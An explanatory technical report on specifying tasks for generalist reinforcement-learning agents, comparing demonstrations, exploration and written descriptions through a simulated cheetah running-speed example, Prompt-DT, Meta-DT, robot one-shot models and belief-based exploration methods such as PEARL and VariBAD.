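# Specifying New Tasks for Generalist Agents: Demonstrations, Exploration and Descriptions

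## How a general agent is told what to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it a high total of numerical rewards. Its best-known successes, such as the programs that mastered Go, each perform a single task. A generalist agent is one program meant for many tasks, including tasks it was not trained on. Unlike a Go program, it needs information about which task it currently faces. A person can provide this by demonstrating the task, by setting up a reward and letting the agent experiment, or by describing the task in words.

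### Tasks and policies

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process. In the definition from *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023), its main parts are a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how actions change the state, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

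A standard test problem makes these terms concrete. A simulated cheetah, flat like a paper cut-out, has to run at a set speed. Finn, Abbeel and Levine used this problem in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), and many later papers reuse it. The state is what the agent observes at one moment. In the version in *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) it consists of 17 numbers for the positions and velocities of the cheetah's joints, and the action drives six leg joints. After each action a physics simulator computes the next state, and the agent receives a reward. An episode, meaning one run from start to finish, lasts 200 steps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Decision Agent*, set the reward at each step to

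r = −|v − g| − 0.05‖a‖²

where v is the current speed, g the target speed and a the action. The second term is a small charge for effort. No run can score above zero, and a cheetah that holds the target speed with little effort comes close to it. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards scaled down by powers of γ. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and training adjusts it until the expected return is as high as possible.

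A family of tasks is a set of Markov decision processes, Mᵢ = ⟨S, A, Tᵢ, Rᵢ, γ⟩, that share states S and actions A but differ in their dynamics Tᵢ or reward Rᵢ. For example, running at 2.3 metres per second and running at 1.0 involve the same body and physics but different rewards. Stronger wind or weaker gravity would change the dynamics instead. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a task as an environment combined with an objective.

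The target speed can't be inferred from the 17 numbers that describe the cheetah's state. A policy that depends on the state alone therefore has to behave the same way whether the target is 0.5 or 2.3. As Grigsby and colleagues point out, training then produces an average policy that is generally not the best one for any particular task. Zhang and colleagues draw target speeds evenly from the range 0.075 to 3.0 metres per second. The best single speed is the midpoint, about 1.54, which misses the target by 0.73 on average. By a rough calculation, this error lowers the return by about 146 points over 200 steps, before any penalty for effort.

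The remedy is to give the policy a second input. Zhang and colleagues assume that some true variable identifies each task, and approximate it with a vector h, the task representation. One policy then serves the whole family:

πᵢ(a | s) = π(a | s, hᵢ)

This is a task-conditioned policy. It turns specifying a task into estimating h, and methods based on demonstrations, exploration and descriptions can be seen as different ways to estimate h.

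In the easiest case, the agent receives a correct label for the task, an approach researchers call multi-task reinforcement learning. Finn, Abbeel and Levine trained an "oracle" policy this way, with the goal speed as an extra input, as an upper bound on what their own method could reach. But even a correct label can be useless for a new task. Beck and colleagues give the example of an agent that knows each task only by its number in a list. The agent can't learn what task 51 requires by training on tasks 1 to 50. A target speed of 2.3 is more helpful, because it lies between speeds the agent has practised. Similarly, a sentence describing a new task helps only if the vector computed from it falls in the right place among the vectors of tasks the agent already performs.

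### Learning to adapt

Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, deals with the harder case in which nobody hands the agent the task's identity. The agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Beck and colleagues describe two nested loops. In the inner loop the agent works on one task, gathers some episodes and adapts its policy, for instance by updating h. The outer loop runs across all the training tasks and changes the adaptation procedure itself, so that the adapted policies earn more. If G(n) is the return of episode n in a trial of H episodes, counted from zero, the outer loop maximises the expected value of

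G(K) + G(K+1) + … + G(H−1)

over the family of tasks. The first K episodes are free, since their returns do not count. With K = 0 the agent pays for every mistake from its first step. With a larger K it can afford to take risks while it finds out what the task is.

Beck and colleagues use a robot chef to illustrate why meta-RL is useful. Every customer's kitchen has its own layout, with pots and spices out of sight in cupboards. Training from scratch in each home would take too long, and the robot's early random movements could be dangerous. With meta-RL, the robot does most of its learning in many practice kitchens and only has to adapt in the customer's home. This requires far more training data than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the adaptation procedure it learns may work badly in a kitchen unlike any of the practice ones.

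Offline meta-RL also removes the practice. In *Meta-DT* (2024), each training task comes with a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states produced by another policy, called the behaviour policy. The agent learns only from these records. This suits settings where experiments are expensive, but Grigsby and colleagues call learning from a fixed dataset harder, because the situations an agent meets when it acts can differ from those in the data.

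Researchers test the agent on held-out tasks. In few-shot testing, the agent first receives a small amount of data from the new task. In zero-shot testing it does not, but definitions vary. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rules out any fine-tuning or adaptation period. *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supplies no recorded runs beforehand but lets the agent revise its task representation from the rewards it observes during the scored run. "Zero-shot reinforcement learning" means fitting a representation to a large dataset labelled with the new task's rewards, which Grigsby and colleagues note makes it unsuited to zero-shot testing in the ordinary sense. In this report, "zero-shot" means that the agent gets no demonstration, exploration or further training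 for the new task.

### One speed, specified three ways

Suppose the cheetah should run at 2.3 metres per second.

One way to specify a task is to demonstrate it. Prompt-DT, a policy built on the same kind of sequence model as today's language models, identifies the task from a short stretch of an expert's run, given as a prompt. If the task is to move at a particular speed, the recorded movements show that speed. Such recordings are hard to obtain, since hardly anyone could steer six simulated joints by hand. For their training data, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate policy on each training speed for 500,000 steps and recorded those policies running. Getting a demonstration at a new speed this way would require solving the task before specifying it.

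The agent can also infer the target speed from changes in the reward, as in *Robust Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-Based Task Sampling* (2022), where it never receives the target. Ignoring the penalty for effort, suppose the cheetah runs at 1.5 and receives a reward of −0.8. The target must be 0.7 or 2.3. If it then speeds up to 1.7 and receives −0.6, the target must be 2.3. Two rewards are enough in principle, but actual methods use more. Finn, Abbeel and Levine collected 20 episodes, or 4,000 steps, for each update of the policy, while *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) reports scores after two episodes in the new task.

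So little exploration is enough only because every step returns an informative reward. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) trains the cheetah with sparse rewards, where most steps give no reward, and describes this problem as considerably more difficult. Exploration also requires someone who already knows the target speed, here 2.3, to write it into the reward formula and provide a way to measure the cheetah's speed.

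That person could simply have told the agent what to do. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the problem, the instruction is "Please run at the target velocity of" followed by the number. A text encoder, a network that turns sentences into vectors, computes h from this sentence before the cheetah takes a step.

Bighashdel and Luck (2026), in *TeNet*, compared verbal instructions with demonstrations. In their system, a language model encodes the instruction, and a second network uses that encoding to generate the roughly 40,000 weights of a small policy. They trained the system to run a simulated cheetah at some speeds and tested it on five others between 0.225 and 2.025 metres per second. The cheetah kept close to each instructed speed, and the returns matched those of Prompt-DT, which needed an expert run for every test speed. When asked for 3.5 metres per second, both systems levelled off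 near 3, about as fast as the simulated body can go. TeNet's result depended on a training step that ties each description to expert runs of the same task. Without that step, it did worse than Prompt-DT on unseen tasks.

An agent can also be given both a description and demonstrations. On the cheetah problem, Zhao and colleagues report an average return of −76.5 when their agent starts with only a description and −67.3 when it also has a few recorded runs, which is a loss of 0.38 points per step compared with 0.34. The recordings helped, but the team also used them to fine-tune the policy, so part of the gain may come from extra training rather than from better information about the target.

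### What each way costs

| | Demonstration | Exploration | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for each new task | A recording of the task done well | Trial runs and a reward to measure them by | A sentence |
| Who can supply it | A skilled person or a policy that already does the task | The agent, once somebody has set up the reward | Anyone who can put the task into words |
| What can go wrong while getting it | No expert exists, or the recording is poor | Damage, or runs that never reach an informative reward | The sentence is vague or leaves something out |
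| Paid once, in training | Many tasks with demonstrations | Many tasks to practise on, or records of them | Many tasks with recorded behaviour and matching text |

The first three rows favour descriptions, at least for a task as easy to state as a speed, but the last row does not. Zhang and colleagues split their 50 cheetah speeds into 45 for training and 5 for testing, and the policies behind the training data took 500,000 steps each, or 22.5 million in total. A sentence can replace the demonstration for the next speed, but the earlier speeds still require this training. The amount of training needed can also grow with the difficulty of the task. When Bighashdel and Luck had a simulated robot arm pick up and place objects, their system succeeded on 80 percent of attempts with 50 tasks available and on 99 percent with 1,600.

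That is worthwhile only if enough new tasks follow. Beck and colleagues make the same point about meta-RL in general, where the agent must adapt often enough to justify the initial training. A factory robot that changes jobs once a year might be better off with one good demonstration.

### The case for words

The idea of using language here is older than current language models. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) called for language to become central to sequential decision problems. They expected it to help most where interaction with the environment is scarce or expensive and people can easily put the relevant knowledge into words. They also distinguished two uses of text. In language-conditional learning, the text is part of the task, as when an instruction sets the goal. The cheetah's instruction is an example.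 In language-assisted learning, the agent could manage without the text but might learn faster with it, for example by reading in a game manual that a key opens doors of its own colour.

Luketina and colleagues also observed that most earlier experiments used artificial language generated from templates. The cheetah's instruction is still a template with a slot for one number. Success is good evidence that a network can turn that number into a way of running, but only weak evidence that it would understand a person who said "a bit faster than a jog".

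Zhang and colleagues criticize the older methods more sharply. They argue that agents that infer their task from expert data or a first round of exploration are limited in generality and practical use because "expensive high-quality samples or explorations are needed to specify any new task", and they propose using text instead. Their own benchmark supports the objection to expert data but not the one to exploration. Producing an expert run at a new speed requires a trained policy, while a few exploratory episodes in a simulator require almost no resources. The objection to exploration is much stronger in the chef's kitchen, where trial runs take up the customer's time and may break the crockery.

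## Learning the task from an expert's demonstration

Prompt-DT (Prompt Decision Transformer) is the demonstration-based agent in the cheetah comparison above. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2022) designed it to take up a new task without changing the network's weights, as they describe in *Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization*. For the cheetah, five steps of an expert's run are enough.

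### From a recorded run to an action

Prompt-DT builds on the Decision Transformer, a method that turns reinforcement learning into a prediction problem. A transformer is a network that learns to continue sequences. Here the sequence consists of recorded steps, each with a reward-to-go, a state and an action. The reward-to-go at step t is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode, at step T:

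r̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

A program can calculate this total for a recorded run, and the network learns which actions go with high and low totals. When the agent acts, its future rewards are unknown, so the user enters a target return and the program subtracts each reward as it comes in. In effect, the network predicts the actions of a run that would reach the target.

Xu and colleagues set the cheetah's target return to 0, the best possible score. But 0 is the best score at every target speed, so it doesn't tell the agent how fast to run. Prompt-DT supplies the missing information by placing m steps of a demonstration in front of the agent's own last k steps:

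(r̂*₁, s*₁, a*₁, …, r̂*ₘ, s*ₘ, a*ₘ, r̂ₜ₋ₖ₊₁, sₜ₋ₖ₊₁, aₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, r̂ₜ, sₜ)

The starred items come from the demonstration, and the network's next output is the action aₜ. For the cheetah, m is 5 and k is 20. Prompt-DT relies on the network's internal processing of the prompt instead of a separate task representation h.

Training repeats four steps:

1. For each training task, the program draws a 20-step stretch from that task's recorded runs.
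2. It draws a prompt from demonstrations of the same task and puts it in front.
3. The network predicts the action at every step, in the prompt as well as in the stretch.
4. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded actions, using a batch that covers all the training tasks.

The prompt is too short to copy from, but it shows which task the stretch belongs to, and the network can use this to lower its error. The weights stay fixed after training. For a new task, the agent receives a prompt, a target return and an empty history, which fills up as it acts.

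Xu and colleagues used 40 target speeds between 0 and 3 metres per second, 35 for training and five for testing. With a five-step prompt, the agent averaged a return of −37.9 on the test speeds, a loss of about 0.19 points per step. A two-step prompt gave −45.3 and a 40-step prompt −34.4. Prompt length matters little because the state includes velocities, so even two steps of a good run nearly reveal the target speed. An agent trained without prompts did much worse, although its history still reflected the rewards it was receiving.

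Most tasks can't be identified from two steps of a demonstration. Prompt-DT failed to generalize on ML10, a benchmark of more varied robot-arm tasks, and Xu and colleagues expected the order of events in a demonstration to matter more for tasks such as using tools in sequence. In such tasks, a fixed snippet may come from the wrong part of the task. *Hierarchical Prompt Decision Transformer* (Wang, Wang and Qi, 2024) therefore retrieves new guidance from the demonstrations at each step, and its agent outperformed the earlier methods on seven benchmark tasks. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) addresses the same problem for robots that make tens to hundreds of decisions per episode, where it matters which part of a demonstration the robot sees and when.

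### Poor prompts

Xu and colleagues studied what happens when the demonstrator isn't an expert, using the log of an agent learning to run. Its first 500 attempts were close to random, the middle 500 were mediocre and the last 500 were expert. They trained Prompt-DT on each group and tested it with prompts from all three.

After training on expert demonstrations, the agent earned high returns with expert or mediocre prompts and low returns with random ones. After training on mediocre demonstrations, random prompts again lowered returns sharply, while expert prompts raised them slightly. After training on random demonstrations, better prompts didn't help. There were only two training runs per condition, but the results are consistent with the agent trying to match the demonstration in its prompt, including its quality. It can't tell which features of the demonstration belong to the task and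 which are the demonstrator's mistakes. A good prompt also can't bring out a skill that was missing from the training data.

More demonstration data can even hurt performance. In a related problem, where a simulated four-legged "ant" must walk in a set direction, the return fell from 410 with a two-step prompt to 324 with a 40-step prompt. Xu and colleagues suspect that some of the supposedly expert runs were bad, so a longer prompt was more likely to include one.

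Milder faults do less damage, and a demonstration with occasional hesitations is still usable. In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to reproduce a drawing from one demonstration. Slowing the demonstration by a factor of 1.25 raised the drawing error from 3.43 to 3.64. Adding three pauses raised it to 4.26, 24 percent above the original error.

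### Replacing the expert with the agent's own runs

*Meta-DT* aims to remove the need for an expert's demonstration. Its agent still uses the Decision Transformer and the short prompt, but it gets the task information from its own experience.

Most of that information comes from a world model, a network trained to predict what the environment will do. An encoder compresses the agent's last four steps, including the rewards, into a vector of 16 numbers. Two other networks use this vector and the current state and action to predict the next reward and the next state. They can predict the reward well only if the vector contains the target speed, or whatever else distinguishes the task. The vector is therefore a task representation h, as defined above, and the agent receives an updated one at every step.

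The agent also gets a prompt, made from runs it has just completed in the new task. A program selects the five-step segment with the largest prediction error,

Σ [ (r − r̂)² + ‖s′ − ŝ′‖² ]

where r and s′ are the reward and next state that occurred, and r̂ and ŝ′ are the world model's predictions. (Here r̂ is a predicted reward, not a reward-to-go.) The idea is that the segment the world model handles worst holds the information that the vector is missing.

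In one set of tests, all agents learned from mediocre data and received some recorded runs of the new task. *Meta-DT*'s agent scored 412 on the ant problem, compared with 287 for Prompt-DT. Without the recorded runs, Prompt-DT lost between 3 and 64 percent of its return, depending on the problem, while *Meta-DT*'s agent lost between 1 and 11 percent. The largest drop came on a problem with only two tasks, running forwards and running backwards, where Prompt-DT fell from 590 to 212. The world model's task vector contributed more to the new agent's performance than the prompt did. On the ant problem, removing the vector lowered the return from 412 to 290, while removing the prompt lowered it to 369.

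*Meta-DT* replaces the expert's demonstration with the agent's own exploration, but this requires a reward function. Even in the test that the team calls zero-shot, the agent works out the task from the rewards it receives during the run.

The size of its advantage is also uncertain. With expert data, Prompt-DT scored higher on the forwards-and-backwards problem, 960 against 875. On the cheetah's speeds, also with expert data, *Meta-DT* reports −133.8 for Prompt-DT, while Xu and colleagues had reported −37.9. Both teams used about 20,000 recorded steps per task, but the recordings came from different learning algorithms, and the reward formulas may differ too. Such a large gap between two measurements of one method is a reason to distrust small differences between methods.

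### Why demonstrations cost so much

Xu and colleagues themselves didn't regard demonstrations as expensive. They argued that a trajectory prompt is easier to obtain than a text prompt, because text needs templates or human annotation. In their experiments this was true. The prompts came from existing datasets, which contained good runs for the test tasks as well as the training tasks. Outside a benchmark no such dataset exists, and the argument for calling demonstrations expensive goes like this:

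- Somebody, or some program, must be able to do the task before the agent is asked to do it.
- The demonstrator needs a body whose movements the agent can make use of.
- The demonstration has to be reasonably good.
- Each new task requires a new demonstration.

If all of this holds, demonstrating tasks takes more effort as their number grows, and the most effort for tasks that nobody can do yet, where a capable agent would be most useful.

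Prompt-DT needs demonstrations from a suitable body because its prompt contains actions. For a robot, these are motor commands, which a video of a person's hands doesn't contain. A common solution is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. Patel and colleagues instead built a handheld gripper with an iPhone attached, which records movements that a robot with the same kind of gripper can follow. Ordinary video of people is easier to collect, but the agent then has to translate the movements of a human body to its own.

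Most published figures on how much demonstration data a task needs are for demonstrations used as training data. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 175 to 250 demonstrations per task for three large robot-learning systems. One of these, RT-1, needed about 130,000 demonstrations for 744 tasks. The paper also cites a system that suggests difficult two-armed tasks need about 8,000 demonstrations each. *Introducing S1*, an August 2026 announcement from the robotics company Skild AI, puts the requirement for a moderately complex task at tens to hundreds of hours of recordings. The requirement can be lower after enough general training. Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026) reports that GEN-1, a model from the company Generalist, needs about one hour of robot data per task after training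 on more than 500,000 hours of physical interaction.

*Why Cost Transparency Matters*, from Robotics Center, a company that sells data collection, puts the full cost of an operator at $36 to $40 an hour and output at 30 to 80 demonstrations a day. Assuming eight-hour days, 200 demonstrations would cost roughly $700 to $2,100 and 8,000 would cost roughly $29,000 to $85,000, before paying for the robot or for supervision. A factory could easily afford the smaller sum for one task, but that sum would be too expensive for a household robot that meets a new task every day.

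The hundreds of demonstrations in these figures teach a robot how to make the movements, which is a different problem from the one Prompt-DT raises. A robot that already knows the movements only has to learn which ones are wanted, and a single demonstration might be enough for that. The objection to specifying tasks by demonstration is therefore weaker than the training figures suggest, provided the robot is already skilled enough.

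Dreczkowski and colleagues show that a robot can learn a task from one demonstration without a large pretrained model. Their robot stores every demonstration. When it receives a task description and a camera image, it retrieves the stored demonstration that best matches the words and the object's shape, moves its gripper to the corresponding position and replays the recorded motion. With three demonstrations per task, this method beat alternatives that had 50. The team then recorded 1,000 tasks, with one demonstration each, in less than 24 hours.

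Each task counted here is a single interaction with a particular object, such as unzipping a certain pink handbag. The gripper must also hold any object exactly as it did in the demonstration. Replaying a motion leaves little room for improvement, so the team expects ordinary neural policies to outperform the method once demonstrations are plentiful.

### What a demonstration leaves open

Even a flawless demonstration that is easy to collect may not identify the task. Suppose an expert cheetah runs steadily at 2.3 metres per second. The task might be to run at that speed, or at whatever speed takes the least effort per metre.

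With an invented effort curve, the two can coincide exactly. Say that running at speed v takes v² + 5.29 units of effort per second, where the constant covers the work of keeping the body moving at all. The effort per metre is this amount divided by v:

c(v) = v + 5.29/v

The slope of this curve, 1 − 5.29/v², is zero at v = √5.29 = 2.3. A cheetah trying to save effort will therefore run at 2.3 and produce the same recording as one told to run at 2.3. Neither a longer recording nor a hundred more on the same track would distinguish the two goals.

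If a smoother track reduces the constant from 5.29 to 4, the most efficient speed falls to 2.0. An agent that learned the task as "run at 2.3" keeps running at 2.3, while one that learned it as "run efficiently" slows to 2.0. A demonstration on the smoother track would have shown which task was intended, but the demonstrator would have had to know that the distinction mattered.

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many rewards can fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. Skalse and colleagues later studied this problem as "partial identifiability", meaning that behaviour can narrow down the possible rewards without singling one out.

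Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes the scores but not the best action in any situation, so an agent that infers the doubled version will behave just as well. The ambiguity is a problem when possible rewards match under the demonstrated conditions but differ elsewhere, like the two explanations of the cheetah's run.

Prompt-DT avoids this problem on the cheetah benchmark because all of its training tasks have the form "run at speed g", so the prompt only has to supply g. The training tasks don't include "run with little effort", and if that were the real task, the agent would misunderstand it without any sign of a problem. The rewards-to-go in the prompt could in principle distinguish the two tasks, since effort and distance from a target speed produce different totals. But they are available only if somebody has already written down the reward for the new task.

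Robots face the same ambiguity with ordinary objects. *ICLR* (2026), which presents a method for learning from demonstrations with visual reasoning, notes that in a cluttered scene the same actions can fit several objectives. A robot that watches someone pick up the leftmost cup, which is also the only red one, can't tell which feature mattered. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Learning for Robots* that a robot may also put an object in the right place and still fail, because the demonstration was meant to show that it should hold the object by the handle. A robot that infers only the end result will miss this requirement, but one that copies everything will repeat the demonstrator's accidents.

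### One demonstration and no further training

In August 2026 two companies presented robot models that attempt new tasks after a single demonstration, with no change to the models' weights. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model with a 30-second memory. An operator places in this memory a recording of 3 to 12 seconds, made with a pair of handheld grippers or by a robot, and the model then controls the robot. Skild AI's S1 takes a video of the whole task, which can show a person's hands, and carries out tasks lasting up to ten minutes.

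| Model | Data for each new task | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5, prompted | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% across 10 short tasks |
| GEN-1.5, briefly trained | 5 minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 83% |
| S1, prompted | One video | 66% of steps in unseen tasks |
| Skild AI's comparison policy, trained on the task | 2,000 demonstrations | 86% |

The two companies count success differently. Generalist's tasks are short single actions, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Skild AI scores each step of a longer task, and when the robot fails a step, a person corrects the failure so that it can attempt the next one. A robot with a 66 percent success rate per step may therefore complete few whole tasks. If the steps were independent, it would complete ten in a row less than 2 percent of the time. S1 did complete longer jobs in the company's showcase, including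 potting a plant and cooking a pancake, but these examples don't show how often it succeeds.

Still, Skild AI estimates that one video is as useful as about 380 training demonstrations, which would take an operator between 5 and 13 working days to record at Robotics Center's rates. In the plant task, S1 began work 11 minutes after the team started recording, which was less time than it had taken to find space for the pot and move the furniture. Skild AI also reports that demonstrations worked much better than written instructions on unseen tasks.

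Higher reliability still requires more data. GEN-1 succeeded up to 99 percent of the time on some tasks with about an hour of data for each, while its successor succeeds 59 percent of the time with a few seconds of data. Generalist calls skills learned from a prompt more brittle than trained ones. An operator may well prefer to record for an hour if a failed attempt would break a jar.

It is also unclear how much these models learn from a prompt. Generalist says that it didn't engineer its test tasks into the training data, but the data could still have included similar tasks. The model learned from recordings in homes, warehouses and factories, which probably included people opening jars. The company compares learning from a few seconds of data to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". If so, the demonstration mostly selects a skill, as it does in Prompt-DT. Skild AI makes the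 stronger claim that S1 was never trained on its showcase tasks and performed movements that were new to it, such as flipping a pancake.

The companies also differ on where the ability comes from. Skild AI trained S1 to have it, using recordings in which a demonstration was the only indication of the task. The demonstration could come from a different room, camera angle or body, so the model had to work out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Generalist says it did not train its model for this and was surprised that prompting worked. The model trained continuously for more than eight months on ordinary activity, and one of the company's guesses is that it learned to continue patterns because physical work is repetitive. Reviewing these results in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, Paxton (2026) writes that developers often need to train robot models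 specifically to use video prompts. Broad knowledge alone doesn't seem to be enough. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* cites a finding that one demonstration brought no overall gain when a language model controlled the robot directly.

Neither company has published an experiment that isolates the cause. Patel and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that others can repeat. They trained their drawing policy on up to 2,000 computer-generated drawings and tested it on new ones drawn by a person. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the policy did better when the demonstrations covered many drawings, with only a few examples of each. The error on new drawings kept falling until the training set had about 1,000 different drawings.

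Unlike Prompt-DT, the policy followed the demonstration from beginning to end, constantly looking up the part that matched its progress. When the researchers erased some of the drawing halfway through, the policy went back to the corresponding point in the demonstration and continued from there.

When its training included little variety, the policy often performed the wrong task. Patel and colleagues trained it on three ways of folding a sweater and tested each 25 times. It succeeded 25, 19 and 15 times. In 12 of the 16 failures it switched to one of the other folds, often completing it competently. A version that received the instruction in words never confused the folds. A word is enough to distinguish three tasks, and a long recording mostly adds irrelevant detail.

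S1 shows how a broadly trained model deals with the ambiguity of a demonstration. In one video, a person waters a plant with a watering can, and the robot, which has only a cup of water, uses that instead. In another, the demonstrator drops an egg too early and makes a mess, but the robot lowers its egg under control. Skild AI concludes that S1 treats a demonstration as a goal rather than as a movement to repeat. That is clearly right for the egg. It would be wrong for Huang and colleagues' handle, where the demonstration is meant to teach how to hold the object, and the company doesn't report a test of that kind. Generalist's model sometimes does more than anyone asked. After brief training on putting one block in one bowl, it has sorted several blocks by colour, which is helpful only if the owner wanted them sorted.

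This moves much of the work of collecting demonstrations from the individual task to the initial training. The model behind Skild AI's 66 percent was trained on 100,000 hours of data, roughly what 50 people could record in a year of full-time work. The company estimates that training a robot separately for each moderately complex task takes tens to hundreds of hours. The initial data therefore equals the data for 1,000 tasks at 100 hours each, or 10,000 tasks at 10 hours each. The comparison is rough because an hour of ordinary video costs less than an hour of teleoperation, but it suggests that the investment makes sense for a company that sells robots to many customers and not for one that needs a few dozen tasks.

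Differences between the demonstrator's body and the robot's have also become less of an obstacle, at least for tasks that people do with their hands. S1 can learn from a video of a person, and GEN-1.5 sometimes can. Generalist also prompted a real robot with a run recorded in a simulator, although the model's training data contained no simulations. A scripted program could therefore provide the demonstration when no person can.

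A demonstration still requires someone or something that can already do the task. A person can easily film themselves potting a plant, but a demonstration for the simulated cheetah has to come from a trained policy.

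## Learning the task by exploring

An agent that learns by exploring doesn't need anyone who can already do the task. It tries different actions and infers from the results what it is supposed to do. How long this takes depends on how much information each reward provides and how well the agent chooses what to try.

### Keeping track of the possible tasks

An exploring agent can keep a belief, which is a probability for each task it might be facing. At first these probabilities match how often each task came up in training. After an action a in state s, the agent observes a reward r and a next state s′, and it can update its belief by Bayes' rule:

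b′(w) = b(w) · P(r, s′ | s, a, w) / Z

Here b(w) is the old probability of task w and b′(w) is the new one. P is the probability of that reward and next state if w is the true task. Z is the sum of b(w) · P over all tasks, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a kitchen robot has to find the salt, which is equally likely to be in any of four cupboards. It looks in the first one and finds nothing, but it overlooks salt that is there one time in five. To update its estimate, the robot can multiply each cupboard's initial probability by the chance that this search would find nothing if the salt were in that cupboard. This gives 1/4 × 1/5 = 0.05 for the first cupboard and 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 for each of the others. Dividing by the sum, 0.8, gives about 6 percent for the first and 31 percent for each of the others. The robot should search another cupboard next, but it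 may have to return to the first.

*Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* explains that if the agent can see the full state, the state and the belief together contain everything it needs to act optimally. The best policy therefore has the form π(a | s, b). The rule for updating the belief doesn't depend on how the agent chose its actions, so a network can learn to form beliefs from old runs by other policies, although this causes trouble when only recorded data is available. Exact updates are feasible only in small problems, so the methods below approximate them with networks.

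### What a reward reveals

Suppose there are K equally likely goals and the agent gets a reward only at the right one. It tries one goal at a time and never repeats a failure. The right goal is equally likely to have any position in the agent's order, so the average number of tries is

(1 + 2 + … + K) / K = (K + 1) / 2

This is 2.5 tries with four goals and 50.5 with 100. The order makes no difference because each failure rules out only one goal.

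The cheetah's reward is much more informative, because it reveals the distance to the target speed. As in the earlier example, one reading leaves two possible targets, and a second reading at any other speed shows which is right. Often one reading is enough, because the cheetah is barely moving at the start of a run and its target can't be negative. A first reward of −2.3, for example, must mean a target close to 2.3. The reward also includes a penalty for effort, but the agent knows its own action and can add the penalty back.

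Random noise in the reward makes this harder, because changing speed by a small amount δ separates the expected rewards under the two targets by only 2δ. The agent therefore has to make a larger change or take more readings, but it still needs only a few readings to choose among infinitely many targets.

Exploration is slow when nearly all wrong attempts earn the same reward, but the same task can be slow or quick to explore depending on the agent's strategy. If the cheetah received a reward only within 0.1 metres per second of its target speed, the range from 0.075 to 3 metres per second would contain about 15 bands, and trying them one by one would take 8 tries on average. A clever agent could instead speed up gradually and pass through all the bands in a single run. Whether an agent learns to do this depends on how it uses its belief.

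### Acting on one guess or on the whole belief

PEARL acts on one guess at a time. Kate Rakelly and colleagues introduced it in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, and a recent survey, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calls it a landmark. Its belief is a normal distribution over the task representation h. A network turns each step cₙ, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state, into a normal distribution of its own. The belief is proportional to the product of these distributions:

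q(h | c₁, …, c_N) ∝ Ψ(h | c₁) × … × Ψ(h | c_N)

The order of the steps doesn't matter, and every additional step narrows the distribution. In a new task the agent repeats three steps:

1. It draws one h at random from its belief.
2. It acts for a whole episode as if this h were correct.
3. It adds the episode to its context and updates the belief.

This strategy is called posterior sampling or Thompson sampling. It explores further than choosing each action at random because the agent carries out a complete plan. Rakelly and colleagues tested it on a navigation problem in which a simulated robot has to find a goal on the edge of a semicircle and gets a reward only when it is close to the goal. When they replaced the distribution over h with a single best estimate, the agent couldn't solve the problem.

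With a goal radius of 0.2, the full version began to adapt after five episodes on average. The counting formula gives a similar number, (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5, if the semicircle has a radius of 1. Its edge is then about 3.1 long and each visit tests a stretch of about 0.4, so eight guesses cover the whole edge.

Jan Humplik and colleagues, in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, compared PEARL on this problem with an agent whose policy receives the whole belief. In each episode, their agent travels along as much of the edge as it can, skipping the parts it has already searched. PEARL goes to a single point and has to wait for the next episode to try another. Its policy has learned the best behaviour for a known goal, which is to go straight there without checking other places on the way, so PEARL wastes most of each trial.

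Humplik's team trained the belief network by telling it the true goal of each training task. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, showed that an agent can learn to act on its belief without this help. A network reads the agent's history and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution over h. A second network, the decoder, uses h to predict the states and rewards of the whole run, including those still to come. Training maximises

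J + λ Σₜ ( E[log p(τ | h)] − KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁) )

J is the expected return, and p(τ | h) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the states and rewards that occur. KL measures how much the belief q changes from one step to the next, and subtracting it discourages changes that don't improve the predictions. λ sets the balance between return and prediction. Because the policy receives both the mean and the spread of the belief, it can learn to search while the spread is wide and stop once it is narrow.

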